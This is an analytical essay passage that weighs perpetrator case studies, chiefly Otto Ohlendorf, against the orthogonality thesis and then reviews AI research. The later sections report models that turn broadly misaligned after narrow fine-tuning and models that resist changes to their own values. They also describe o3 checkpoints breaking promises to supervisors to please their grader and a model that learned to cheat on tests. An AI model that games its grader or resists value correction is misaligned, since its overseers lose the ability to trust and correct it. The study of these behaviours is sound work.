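| Number | 10,000 | 90,000 |
| Willing to kill | 100 | 2,700 |
| Willing and in a senior post | 5 | 3 |
| Deaths caused | 5,095 | 5,697 |
| Deaths per 1,000 men | 510 | 63 |

Very able people are a third as likely as others to be willing to commit violence, yet they cause eight times as many deaths per person. A criminologist counting offenders would conclude that ability protects against violence, even though a historian counting victims would blame the able. Neither would be mistaken, but only the rate of offenders is evidence of how common harmful values are among able people.

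The table simplifies how organised killing works. Senior officials rarely kill a thousand people themselves, so the same deaths count toward both the person who gave the order and those who carried it out. Another official might have filled the post and given the same order, and then removing the first one would have saved nobody.

Public office can also give one person the power to prevent harm. Jean-Baptiste Habyalimana, the Tutsi prefect of Butare, used his post to protect thousands of people for a time, keeping his part of Rwanda largely peaceful for nearly two weeks while killing spread elsewhere. The extremist government then removed him and had him killed. McDoom reports that the violence in Tare began the day after the new president visited the district to mobilise the Hutu population.

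Court data give only a rough idea of how concentrated the harm was. Nyseth Nzitatira and colleagues estimate that 11% of violent offenders in Rwanda accounted for 25% of the violent crimes. These figures are based on crimes that led to convictions and don't attribute to each organiser a share of the deaths he brought about, so they probably understate the influence of a few well-placed people.

### The no-correlation claim for humans

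The no-correlation claim is false for conduct in general. In Sweden and Finland, men with higher test scores have fewer convictions for violence, and at least in Sweden this holds even when brothers are compared with each other.

Studies of organised violence show no consistent relationship between ability or education and participation. Officers with poor academy records were more likely to join Argentina's Battalion 601, while German doctors were more likely than other men to join the SS, and Rwandans who had finished primary school were, if anything, more likely to take part. College made little difference to who joined the Islamic State. These studies measure different things, and education is a poor measure of ability, but a strong general tendency in either direction should have appeared in more than one or two of them. The relationship seems more likely to depend on what the organisation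 offers and on who has most to gain or lose by refusing.

The claim is best supported when it concerns values alone. Intelligence and dark traits are so weakly correlated that a person's IQ is almost useless for predicting how callous or manipulative they are. Even so, Aaronson's milder view, that intelligence and goals are largely but not completely independent, fits the human data slightly better than complete independence does. The relationship seems to be weak, and its strength may differ between settings such as a bar fight and a government ministry.

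## What perpetrators' actions reveal about their final goals

Suppose a historian had complete records and found that very able people took part in atrocities as often as everybody else. This would solve the selection problems, but it would not by itself show anything about final goals. The fourth line of the inference is that perpetrators' actions show what they valued, but two people who want the same things for their own sake can act very differently if they believe different things or answer to different superiors.

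### Four explanations of the same act

Imagine an officer who orders his men to shoot the civilians of an occupied town. There are at least four explanations of what he wants:

- He has a harmful final goal. He wants these people to suffer or die, even if he gains nothing else from it.
- He has ordinary final goals, such as status, safety or the respect of his comrades, and killing is his means of reaching them. The career pressure on the Argentine officers who joined Intelligence Battalion 601 belongs here.
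- He has ordinary moral goals and a false belief. He wants to protect innocent people and wrongly thinks that the civilians threaten them.
- He cares only about his own group. He would make sacrifices for his own people, but the lives of outsiders count for little or nothing.

These officers would behave differently if their circumstances changed:

| Explanation | If he could leave at no cost to himself | If he learned that the civilians were harmless |
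|---|---|---|
| Harmful final goal | Stays | Carries on |
| Ordinary goals, harmful means | Leaves | Carries on while it pays |
| False belief about a threat | Stays out of duty | Stops |
| Concern limited to his own group | Stays if the killing helps his group | Stops unless the killing helps his group in some other way |

The explanations can also combine. An officer may think the civilians are dangerous, care little about them and want a promotion as well.

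A court can often ignore all this. Jones quotes a passage that mentions a killer's standing with his comrades and his hopes of promotion, and concludes that "the motive is unimportant if he killed willingly." That is a reasonable way to decide guilt, but it leaves open whether an able man had unusual final goals.

Historians disagree about motives even when they study the same men, as they did with Reserve Police Battalion 101. According to Penn State's *Nazis German Perpetrators and Their Motivations*, Browning emphasised conformity, deference to authority and career ambition, and gave racism and propaganda a secondary role. Goldhagen reinterpreted the evidence and blamed an "eliminationist anti-Semitism" in German society. If Browning is right, most of the policemen had ordinary goals. Goldhagen's account is compatible with any of the other three explanations, because an antisemite may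 want Jews dead as an end in itself, believe they are dangerous or not care what happens to them.

### Otto Ohlendorf's career and loyalties

Ohlendorf, who commanded Einsatzgruppe D, is a good test case because he talked so much. The judges at his trial, whose verdict appears in Famous Trials' *Otto Ohlendorf*, wrote that the evidence could reveal two Ohlendorfs, one a scholar and humanitarian, the other an SS general. They praised him for speaking frankly about the killings and left it to others to analyze the scholar.

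Ambition doesn't explain Otto Ohlendorf's part in the killings well. According to the Holocaust Historical Society's *Otto Ohlendorf*, he joined the Nazi Party in May 1925, when he was 18 and the party had little to offer an ambitious young man. He already directed a department of the RSHA before he went to the Soviet Union, according to The National WWII Museum's *Otto Ohlendorf, Einsatzgruppe D, and the ‘Holocaust by Bullets’*. He returned to desk work at the RSHA in 1942 and took a senior post in the economics ministry a year later. It is hard to see what he gained from the killing that he could not have had by staying in Berlin. However, Himmler disliked him, so he may have felt he had something to prove.

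He also tried to avoid the posting. In the trial transcript in *The Einsatzgruppen Case*, on the Holocaust history website PHDN, he says that Heydrich ordered him three times to join the Einsatzgruppen and that he got out of it twice. He said he refused because he was neither a soldier nor a policeman and had more important work in Berlin. He said he learned about the killing order only later, so these refusals are not evidence that he was reluctant to kill.

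Ohlendorf stayed in command for about a year. When his lawyer asked why he had not pretended to be ill, he answered that he would have "betrayed my men" and that a successor might not have looked after them as well. When the army's local chief of staff threatened to request his dismissal, he defended himself against the complaints, though he could have let them stand and gone home. Loyalty to comrades and concern for his reputation, both ordinary motives, could explain why he didn't leave. According to a courtroom portrait on PHDN, he asked the Allies three times in May 1945 to arrest him as an official of a government he thought still existed, which suggests that he cared about his standing even after the defeat.

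Paul Blobel, another defendant, said he had joined the party and the SS to improve his finances, not because he believed in Nazism. He was an architect who had lost his commissions and savings in the economic crisis. His unit took part in the massacre at Babi Yar. If both men were telling the truth, an ideologue and a man who had needed work committed the same kind of act, and a list of killers would not show the difference in their motives.

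### Ohlendorf's beliefs about the victims

Ohlendorf told the court that Germany had been defending itself against Bolshevism and that Jews were Bolshevism's main supporters in the Soviet Union. In the same part of the transcript, as recorded by PHDN, he claimed that Jews had held up to 90% of the leading posts in Crimea. If he sincerely believed all this, he might have had the same moral goals as other people but been disastrously wrong about the facts.

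Someone who cares about innocent people and thinks a whole population may be dangerous has a strong reason to find out whether it is. Ohlendorf admitted that "none of us examined" whether the victims were or would become a danger. When asked why his men had killed Roma, he cited the supposed spying of Roma in the Thirty Years War, three centuries earlier, and referred the court to Friedrich Schiller and the novelist Ricarda Huch. Some other SS men left settled Roma alone, but The National WWII Museum reports that Ohlendorf had Roma murdered wherever his unit found them.

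A sharper test is how the Nazis treated two small communities in the south of the Soviet Union, the Karaims and the Krimchaks. The Karaims practised a form of Judaism, but the Nazi authorities counted only the Krimchaks as Jews by descent. Berlin ordered Ohlendorf to kill the Krimchaks and spare the Karaims, and under questioning he agreed that the only difference between them was "blood". He explained that, in Nazi ideology, people of Jewish descent were particularly suited to Bolshevism. Nothing a Krimchak did could have disproved this. Perpetrators who believe that people are a threat whatever they do act the same way as those who want to be rid of them.

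The killing of the children is even harder to explain by a false belief alone. In the trial record in Mazal Library's *Nuernberg Military Tribunal*, the prosecutor asked Ohlendorf what threat a child could have been to the army. Ohlendorf answered that the order aimed at permanent security, because children whose parents the Germans had killed would grow up to be just as dangerous. A person who gave much weight to children's lives would not kill them because of what they might do in fifteen years.

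### Why an act doesn't separate beliefs from values

A simple calculation shows why it is difficult to infer someone's values from his actions. Suppose a wartime officer considers only lives saved and lost. Let *p* be the number of deaths on his own side that he expects each prisoner to cause if spared. Let *w* be the value he gives to a prisoner's life, as a fraction of the value he gives to a life on his own side. He will kill the prisoners if *p* is greater than *w*.

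One officer thinks half the prisoners will kill somebody (*p* = 0.5) and values a prisoner's life at 0.6, so he lets them live. A colleague with the same values thinks nearly every prisoner will kill somebody (*p* = 0.9), so he shoots them. A third officer has a much more realistic view of the danger (*p* = 0.01) but values a prisoner's life at only 0.001, so he shoots them too.

The two officers who shoot have very different beliefs and values. A historian can infer from the shooting only that *p* was greater than *w* for each of them. If both learned that the true figure was 0.005, the officer who overestimated the danger would stop and the indifferent one would continue. To tell them apart, we would need to know how each man reacted to new information, or whether he looked for any. The calculation also leaves out the strong rule most people have against killing defenceless prisoners.

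The same calculation applies to Ohlendorf's answer about children. If even he thought that only a few of them would ever harm a German, he must have placed very little value on their lives. His false belief would then explain what he did only in combination with his limited concern for them.

### How far Ohlendorf's concern extended

Much of his testimony fits this limited concern. He said he had protested when he first heard the order. When the prosecutor asked why, he replied that nothing was worse for people spiritually than having to shoot the defenceless. In October 1941 he complained to Himmler about the "inhuman burden" on his men. As Earl explains, he had them fire together from a distance, which made each man feel less responsible. He also claimed to have made the shootings as easy as possible for the victims, but he talked most about the suffering of the shooters.

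SS leaders openly encouraged this attitude. In their opening statement, which Harvard Law School has online, the prosecutors quoted a speech that Himmler gave to SS generals in October 1943. He said that the fate of Russians and Czechs did not interest him and that the duty of the SS was to "our people and our blood". Ohlendorf confirmed that he had heard Himmler address the generals that year. But Ohlendorf had already left the Soviet Union by then, so the speech is better evidence of what the SS taught than of what Ohlendorf thought in 1941.

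One of his answers doesn't fit. When the prosecutor asked whether he would have killed his own sister if she had come under the order, he called the question frivolous, then said he would have if it had been absolutely necessary militarily. Taken literally, this puts obedience above his own family. But he was on trial for his life, and if he had said no, the prosecutor would have asked why he hadn't refused to kill other people's sisters.

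Ohlendorf's legal strategy affects how much we can trust the rest of his testimony. He pleaded that he had acted under orders, and the prosecutor pointed out that this plea would fail if he had agreed with them, so he needed to call the order wrong. He also claimed that Germany had been in a state of emergency, so he needed to call the victims a threat. He said both, but when the prosecutor pressed him on whether the order was *morally* wrong, he refused to judge. His claim that he received the order shortly before the invasion is also doubtful. Earl writes that the units mostly limited their killing of Jews to men until August 1941, and historians still argue about what the commanders knew beforehand.

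He claimed that he had never hated an enemy and that he removed any man who enjoyed the shootings. By his own account, he was still helping individual Jews to emigrate from Germany in 1941. He also agreed with the army to spare a large number of Jewish farmers because killing them would have disrupted the economy, but Himmler overruled him. A man whose overriding goal was to kill every Jew would probably not have done these things. He might still have wanted a Europe without Jews for its own sake and been patient about achieving it. The prosecution argued that a theory of racial superiority, not military necessity, had dictated the killings, but that theory combined false beliefs about other peoples with contempt for them.

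Ohlendorf's conduct is easiest to explain by very limited concern for outsiders, racist beliefs that he made no effort to check, and loyalty to his men and the state. His testimony and career can be explained without a harmful final goal, but they don't rule one out.

### Motives that most people share

Apart from a harmful final goal, the explanations all rely on motives that most people would recognise in themselves. Evolution gives a reason to expect this. Genes for helping relatives can spread because relatives are likely to carry the same genes. According to a rule from the biologist William Hamilton, such a gene spreads when

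*r* × *b* > *c*

where *c* is the cost to the helper, *b* is the benefit to the relative (both counted in offspring) and *r* is how closely the two are related. For full siblings *r* is ½, so giving up one child's worth of reproduction pays, in evolutionary terms, if a brother gains more than two.

Other motives have similar explanations. People can benefit from helping someone unrelated who returns the favour, but only if they notice cheats and stop helping them. This could be why people resent those who take without giving, and why, in economic experiments, many will pay to punish a cheat they will never meet again. High status brought our ancestors allies and mates, and a loyal group could defend itself better than a divided one. People love their children and want their comrades' respect for their own sake, without calculating these benefits.

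Bostrom expects some of these motives even in intelligent aliens, if they evolved in societies. He mentions protecting offspring, loyalty to one's group, resentment of free-riders and concern for reputation. None of these reliably leads to kindness. A soldier who shoots villagers to avoid letting his comrades down, or to avenge a friend, is acting on motives from this list.

To show how alike people are, Bostrom asks readers to imagine the brains of Hannah Arendt and Benny Hill side by side. You might not be able to tell whose was whose, and under a microscope you would find the same layers and types of neuron. He thinks the two personalities seem far apart because we measure the difference on a scale made for people. In a footnote, he adds that differences that look small can profoundly affect how a brain works.

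Yudkowsky gives a genetic argument for what evolutionary psychologists call the psychological unity of humankind. Complicated mental machinery, such as the capacity for anger, needs many genes that work together. If it needed six, and each were present in only 10% of people, the chance of somebody having all six would be 0.1⁶, or one in a million. The genes would almost never be useful, so natural selection would hardly favour them. Each gene has to become common before others that depend on it can spread, so nearly everybody has the machinery by the time it is complicated. Yudkowsky allows for differences between the sexes, and for single mutations that break something or slightly improve it.

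This argument applies to which parts people have, and much less to how strong those parts are. Everyone may inherit the machinery for pity, while some people feel ten times as much pity as others. The requirement that genes be nearly universal is also a little too strict. If a gene helps only alongside another that 20% of people have, and does no harm otherwise, it has a fifth of the advantage it would have if everyone had the other, but it can still spread.

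### What a narrow range of goals can show

If researchers studied the relationship between height and weight by measuring only people who weigh between 70 and 71 kilograms, they would find short, heavily built people and tall, thin ones, and almost no correlation. Because weight hardly varies in this sample, they would be wrong to conclude that it is unrelated to height.

Statisticians call this restriction of range. If the relationship is a straight line with an even scatter around it, and the sample is restricted on only one of the two traits, the correlation in the sample is

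*r*′ = *ru* ÷ √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²)

Here *r* is the correlation in the wider population (not Hamilton's *r*), and *u* is the spread of the restricted trait in the sample divided by its spread in that population. Suppose *r* is 0.5 and *u* is 0.1. Then *r*′ is 0.05 ÷ √0.7525, or about 0.06, so a fairly strong correlation almost disappears in the sample.

If Bostrom is right about how close human minds are to one another, people's final goals cover only a tiny part of the possible range. A sample with so little variation cannot show that goals vary freely with ability. Nobody can put a number on *u* here, and a correlation across all possible minds is undefined until someone specifies how to sample them. The direction of the problem is still clear, because able and less able people could have much the same final goals just by being the same species, whatever the relationship between goals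 and ability is elsewhere.

The same problem affects anyone who cites humans as evidence for the opposite view. Nearly all brilliant people care about their friends, but this doesn't show that brilliance makes people care, because nearly everyone else cares about their friends too.

### Ideology, cruelty and psychopathy

Someone who accepts the argument from educated perpetrators could reply that this makes people sound far too similar, and that it seems perverse to say a torturer and a nurse want the same things. Some people with psychopathy feel almost no pity. Others enjoy hurting people, and Ohlendorf's rule about men who enjoyed the shootings suggests that he expected to meet some. People also give up money, comfort and sometimes their lives for a nation, a religion or a revolution.

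Psychopathy is the easiest of these to fit into the shared range. A man who feels no pity lacks a restraint, but he usually still wants money, excitement and admiration, as other people do. Cruelty for its own sake is different, because a person who enjoys another's pain has a harmful final goal. That goal may grow out of the common desires to dominate rivals and punish enemies, but it is still a final goal.

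Ideology is the hardest case because it includes claims about the world as well as goals. Many Nazis would have said that they wanted to save Germany, and that persecuting Jews was how to do it. On this account, they had a familiar goal, loyalty to a group, and appalling beliefs about what it required. But people can come to value a means as an end, and Bostrom remarks that they often seem happy to let their final goals drift. Ohlendorf was 34 when he took command and had spent almost half his life in the Nazi movement. He could have joined it to seek national revival and come to value racial purity for itself, possibly without noticing.

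The reply is therefore right that people differ in their final values, and these differences matter enormously to other people. The difference between a man who pities children and one who doesn't may be tiny compared with the range of possible minds, but it can determine whether a village survives. People vary enough in callousness for psychologists to study whether it is correlated with ability, and the correlations they have found are weak. But every goal in the reply concerns other people, groups or how society should be run, as one would expect of a social animal, so the range of final values is still narrow.

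### Why ability did not correct the beliefs

A second reply doesn't depend on unusual goals. If Ohlendorf acted on a false belief, he failed to correct it despite his ability, even with tens of thousands of lives at stake. He had studied law at good universities, and his department in Berlin produced reports on what Germans really thought. He agreed in court that killing civilians without trial was murder under international law, but he also said he had never thought Hitler's order illegal. His education seems mainly to have given him better excuses, such as the one from Schiller.

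This is a serious objection to the view that able people behave better because they see the facts more clearly. It shows that ability doesn't always have this effect. To find out how often it does, a historian would need to know how many people at each level of ability believed in the supposed Jewish threat, and what access they had to better information.

Ohlendorf's treatment of the farmers suggests why his ability made so little difference. When killing them would have damaged the economy the army relied on, he considered the consequences and changed his plans. He could examine an order when he cared about the result. But he never examined whether the people he killed were dangerous, most likely because their lives did not matter enough to him.

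## From human cases to artificial intelligence

The dispute over the orthogonality thesis is partly about whether a mind far more able than Ohlendorf's could reason well and still keep a terrible goal. The two main defences of the thesis are about what kinds of agent someone could build, so they rely very little on historical evidence.

### Building an agent with a chosen goal

Bostrom's point that a search for good plans can serve any goal is easiest to see in a planning program, which predicts what each plan would lead to and then scores the results. If an engineer replaces only the scoring rule, the program predicts as well as before but plans for a different goal.

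Armstrong makes a similar point with an oracle, a hypothetical superintelligent machine that only answers questions, and does so accurately. An engineer could connect it to an ordinary human-level AI with any goal. The AI would ask the oracle what each option would lead to and pick the best one, so the two machines together would be a superintelligent agent with that goal. Anyone who thinks such an agent is impossible must therefore think the oracle can't be built. But Armstrong assumes that a machine can predict the world superbly without having goals that interfere with its predictions, which is close to what he is trying to prove.

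Armstrong also argues that anyone who denies the thesis must believe there is some goal that no efficient machine could have, even if a whole society spent a million years and enormous resources trying to build one that had it. Anyone who believes that all superintelligences end up with the same few goals must also believe that this would happen even if their builders saw it coming and did everything they could to prevent it. Armstrong thinks this makes such convergence very unlikely, though he is less sure that *every* goal is reachable in practice.

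In one part of his paper, Armstrong uses human cases to show how varied the goals of human-level AIs could be. He argues that if a single person ever had a goal, people who can build such an AI could build one that shares it, for instance by copying that person's brain in software. One case of a goal is enough for this argument, however it was selected. Armstrong also allows for a selection effect, saying that biographies of famous people understate the variety of human motives because their societies had to let them rise to prominence. Human cases only cover goals that people have had, so for other goals he relies on engineering, such as rewarding a machine for more and more extreme versions of a human goal.

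He also mentions people who organise the logistics of genocide because they need the salary. He treats this work as an instrumental goal, where the employer chooses the task and the employee supplies the ability. An engineer could combine both roles in one machine, with a simple part that measures progress towards some goal and a clever part that is rewarded for that progress. The salary explanation fits what we know about many perpetrators better than the idea that they had strange final goals. Blobel, if he told the truth, joined the SS for money and then used his abilities for whatever tasks it gave him.

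### Whether an able mind would revise a bad goal

The best-known objection appeals to the fact that people reflect on their goals all the time. Müller and Cannon (2021) argue in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* that warnings about AI use the word "intelligence" in two senses. The orthogonality thesis requires only instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given goal. The claim that a superintelligent machine would escape human control requires general intelligence, which covers everything people can do and more, including reflecting on goals. Someone brought up to care only about paperclips could come to see that goal as pointless and give it up.

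Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved program for the board game Go. People who worry about such programs expect it to realise that it could win by robbing a bank and bribing its opponent, but not that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon find it arbitrary to expect the first realisation but not the second. They accept the orthogonality thesis for instrumental intelligence, but doubt that a machine with only that kind of intelligence could threaten humanity.

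Olle Häggström replies in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* that an agent needs some standard for judging its goals. Suppose a paperclip maximiser considers whether to care about ecosystems instead. Its only standard is the number of paperclips, and switching would normally mean fewer of them, so it keeps its goal. But it would switch to save the paperclips if, for example, a stronger machine threatened to destroy them all otherwise.

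Häggström thinks people change their goals more easily because they don't clearly know what their final goals are. If so, human experience is a poor guide to a machine with one precise goal, but it may be a better guide to a machine whose goals are as muddled as ours.

Dung separates knowing what is right from wanting to do it. A superintelligence might write better ethics papers than any philosopher and still have no reason to act on them. He compares the superintelligence to a footballer who wants his team to win. The footballer has a reason to keep that goal, because if it changed, he might join the other side and help beat his own team.

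Moral realists, who think there are moral facts that don't depend on anyone's opinion, can make a stronger objection by adding strong internalism, the view that anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is motivated to do it. On these views, a superintelligence that discovered the moral facts would be motivated to follow them. Dung cites a 2020 survey in which 65% of specialists in metaethics leaned towards realism and 41% towards internalism. The share who leaned towards both could be anywhere from about 7% to 41%, and Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism.

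He answers that internalism is about what counts as a sincere moral judgement and doesn't predict how anyone will behave. If a machine says that killing is wrong and then kills everyone, an internalist will conclude that it never sincerely judged killing to be wrong, but everyone is dead whether or not the judgement was sincere.

Bostrom replies differently, using an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday, so he would choose agony on a Tuesday over a mild ache on a Wednesday. This preference may be irrational, but he could still be brilliant at arranging his week around it. Similarly, even if a fully rational being would see the moral facts and follow them, a machine could be superb at planning without being fully rational in that sense.

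These replies are good defences of what is possible, but they don't show how often a machine that learns a lot about morality would also come to care about it. According to Dung, the philosopher Peter Railton suggests that moral learning and other kinds of learning depend on each other, partly because of evidence that psychopaths have cognitive deficits. If he is right, a brilliant but immoral machine could be possible and still be unlikely. Dung rejects this argument too, because skill at moral reasoning doesn't give a machine a motive to act on it. The human data also support Railton only weakly, since intelligence and psychopathy are barely correlated, although intelligence tests may miss much of what he has in mind.

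### Where educated perpetrators help each side

Educated perpetrators are evidence against the view that able people reliably correct their goals. Ohlendorf had five years between leaving the Soviet Union and his trial, and he still refused to say that the killing order was morally wrong. But Müller and Cannon claim only that a generally intelligent agent *could* revise its goals, and they can point out that a superintelligence would be much more able than Ohlendorf.

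The argument from educated perpetrators also has a selection problem. Someone who was drawn to a murderous movement at 20, thought about it and left at 22 probably doesn't appear on any list of perpetrators. Suppose 100 able young men join such a movement, and 60 reconsider and leave before the killing starts. A historian who studies only the other 40 will find that none of them reconsidered in time, and could easily conclude that reflection never changes anyone.

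Perpetrators would support Dung's argument if they knew that what they were doing was morally wrong. Ohlendorf agreed that killing civilians without trial was murder under international law, but that is a judgement about law rather than morality. A better example would be an official who thought deportations were wrong but organised them to keep his job. Even he probably had some wish to do right, which his other wishes outweighed, whereas a paperclip maximiser has no such wish.

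Dung himself says that intelligence and final goals might be orthogonal in AI "but not in humans". If he is right, the orthogonality thesis could still be true of machines even if a perfect study of human perpetrators found a strong link between ability and decency.

### How AI systems get their goals

Bostrom argues that an artificial mind need not have any of the motives he expects in evolved creatures. Language models, the AI systems people now use, acquire their dispositions in two main ways. Developers first train a model to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of human writing. Later they use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks, a grader (usually another program) scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores.

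Dung thinks reinforcement learning gives some support to the orthogonality thesis. He compares the scoring rule to a final goal, and skill at getting a high score to intelligence. The same kind of system can learn to get very good at maximising almost any score, however silly. Some video-game systems, for example, have become very good at collecting points indefinitely by going round in circles.

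But the scoring rule does not always determine what a system learns to pursue. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites a game-playing agent that was rewarded in training for collecting a coin but learned to run to the right instead. When running right leads to the coin, both habits earn the same reward, so training doesn't favor one over the other. Developers therefore have less control over a system's goals than over its rewards.

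Human evidence could understate how varied AI goals can be, because people share evolved motives that a machine may lack. Developers can also copy a machine, edit the copy and train it to pursue something no human has ever wanted.

It could also *overstate* the variety of goals that AI systems actually have. People grow up in different families, religions and centuries, whereas leading language models learn from much of the same text, and companies train them to do similar jobs. Armstrong expects designers to aim for a narrow range of goals. Bostrom wrote in 2012 that it would be easier to build an AI with a simple goal, like counting sand, than one with human-like values. That is plausible if a programmer has to write the goal by hand. But a language model learns a great deal about human values before anyone gives it a task, though it can know about values without having them. Human writing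 also includes perpetrators' excuses, not only condemnations of what they did.

Which of these effects is larger probably depends on how heavily future training continues to rely on human text. Experiments on existing models give some idea of what training does now.

### Narrow training that changes broad conduct

In 2025, Betley and colleagues further trained language models on examples of insecure code. The models then gave harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to code. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), which summarises this research, describes broad misalignment on open-ended questions about power, harm and social views. The models could still refuse direct requests for harmful help, so they had not simply lost their safeguards. Later researchers produced the same effect in the Qwen, Llama and Gemma model families with bad medical advice, risky financial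 advice and recommendations for extreme sports.

Researchers could make a model behave much worse with a single rank-1 adapter, which is a very small change to the model. Suppose one layer contains a table of 4,000 by 4,000 numbers, or 16 million. A rank-1 adapter adjusts the whole table using one column and one row, which together have only 8,000 numbers. Such a small change is unlikely to replace most of what the model knows. A capable model's behavior can therefore probably become much worse while its abilities stay largely the same.

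At least for AI, this is better evidence about able wrongdoers than any biography, because the researchers created the wrongdoer themselves and kept the original system for comparison. A historian has to find a perpetrator and guess what he would otherwise have been like.

The result also counts against the idea that a model's goals vary freely, one at a time. If they did, training a model on bad code would not affect its opinions about power. Perhaps the model has learned from human writing that people who secretly sabotage code also tend to behave badly in other ways, and adopts the whole character. This is a guess, but *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that what was already in the model matters. The misalignment was broad but uneven across questions, and the model's internal activity before the narrow training could predict how well it would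 score on particular questions afterwards.

### Values that become more alike with scale

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, measured the preferences of 23 language models over 500 possible outcomes. One outcome was receiving a pet parrot, and another was AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed each model two outcomes at a time, asked which it preferred, and repeated the question with the order reversed. They then looked for a set of scores that would reproduce the answers:

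P(model prefers x to y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) ÷ √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Here μ is an outcome's average score, σ is how much the score fluctuates, and Φ converts the result into a probability using the bell curve. If x scores one point more than y and both fluctuate by one point, the model should choose x about 76% of the time.

More capable models gave answers that fitted such scores better. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples were circular (preferring x to y, y to z and z to x). The scores of different models also became more alike as capability rose.

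Mazeika and colleagues suspect that more capable models have more similar values because they were trained on overlapping text. If 23 pupils of one teacher have similar opinions, and the best pupils are the most similar, this may only show who listened most carefully. The similarity could also support the view that intelligence leads minds to the same values. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need equally capable models trained on very different texts.

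The models share some good values and some bad ones. More capable models were more averse to gaining power by force, but they were more opposed to future changes in their own values. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. These results come from multiple-choice questions. Even the largest models picked their highest-scoring option only a little over 60% of the time when they could answer freely. The models date from early 2025 or before, so newer ones may differ.

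Mazeika and colleagues then trained a model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly. This reduced the model's political bias, even in situations the training had not covered, which should not have happened if ability fixed a model's values.

### Models that follow the grader

To find out whether an officer shot civilians because he thought they were dangerous, a historian would ideally rerun his life with a different belief. Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, did something like this with AI models to measure reward-seeking, which they define as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. Reward-seeking is normally hard to detect because a model that aims to please the grader acts the same way as one that aims to do what its developers intend, whenever the grader rewards what the developers intend.

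The experiment had three steps:

1. Make two copies of a model.
2. Train each copy on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, articles and papers. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing a task at all costs and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other's, it is the other way round.
3. Give both copies a coding task in which they can finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor, and count how often they break it.

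The documents never described how AI models behave, so the copies had nothing to imitate. Setting the grader against the leadership also mattered, because a model that read only about the grader might have assumed that its developers wanted the same thing.

Højmark and colleagues applied this to two stages of a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3, with about 300 trials per condition:

| Stage of training | Promise broken if the grader rewards finishing | Promise broken if the grader rewards honesty | Odds ratio |
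|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 2.1 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 68 |

Later in training, the model's honesty depended far more on what it thought the grader wanted. Another test makes it less likely that this was only because the late model had absorbed the documents better. In 14 sets of coding tasks, the copies had to choose between harmless styles, such as single or double quotation marks. As training went on, they increasingly followed the grader's preferences over those of users and developers, while their preferences among the other authorities changed comparatively little.

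The method also worked on models already known to favour a particular party. Højmark and colleagues trained each of three models to please the grader, the users or the leadership, and on short programming tasks the method identified the right party each time. They separately tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat on tests. Its average shift towards the grader's preference was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

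OpenAI had given these o3 checkpoints no safety training, so the figures don't describe the o3 that the public used. They also don't identify a final goal, since the definition of reward-seeking covers two motives. A model may seek approval for its own sake, or it may seek approval to keep its developers from changing some other goal. An ambitious officer and a true believer can be just as hard to tell apart while their superiors are watching.

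Teun van der Weij and colleagues ask more generally why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces their mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that cause this, which should help researchers test explanations that have so far been mostly qualitative. In one such explanation, Højmark and colleagues expect further reinforcement learning to make models rely more on following the grader's preferences, because this strategy scores well in many environments.

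An invented example shows why this might happen. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 training attempts. A trick that works in only one programming exercise can earn reward in all 10,000 if every attempt uses that exercise, but in only 100 if the attempts are spread evenly over 100 exercises. Working out what the grader rewards can earn reward in all 10,000 either way. Variety therefore weakens the narrow trick relative to the general strategy.

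In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (4 December 2026), vigji reported trying to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, but the effect did not replicate. This was a course project on one model, and Olmo 3's training may have differed from o3's in ways that matter, but the result is a reason not to assume that all reinforcement learning produces reward-seekers.

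### Possible goals and likely goals

These experiments are mostly about which goals training makes *likely*. Suppose one training method produces 100 highly capable models, of which 90 follow the grader against their developers' wishes, and another produces 100 equally capable models, of which 10 do. How likely a highly capable model is to follow the grader then depends on which method the developers used, though both outcomes are possible with either method.

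Within a single method or group of models, ability and values can be strongly related. In the o3 run, loyalty to the grader increased with training. Among the models that Mazeika and colleagues tested, the more capable ones tended to be more averse to taking power by force. Neither finding contradicts the orthogonality thesis as Bostrom and Armstrong state it, because a different method could have produced an equally able model with other values. Both findings would count against the thesis if it were read as a claim that ability and values are uncorrelated.

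The thesis is therefore of limited use for predicting what the next model will be like. Armstrong says it is relevant in practice mainly as a warning to designers that high intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals. A forecast also requires knowing what behavior the training rewards, which text the model has learned from and how carefully the developers check the result.

### Selection in reports of model behaviour

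Researchers can run the same model hundreds of times and count every result, so within an experiment they have the denominator that historians usually lack. They still choose which models to test, which questions to ask and which results to publish.

Højmark and colleagues label the transcripts they print as cherry-picked. They also report that two o3 checkpoints reasoned explicitly about the grader in 30–32% of transcripts, but on tests designed to bring out reward-seeking. They cite a better estimate of a base rate from Anthropic, whose monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected signs of unspoken grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes. The two figures aren't directly comparable because the models and measures differ, but only Anthropic's comes from a sample of ordinary training.

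When misalignment is as uneven as Zhang and colleagues found, the measured rate depends heavily on the choice of questions. A model that gives harmful answers to ten questions 40% of the time and to 90 others 1% of the time has an average rate of 4.9%. But a paper that used only the ten most revealing questions would correctly report 40%.

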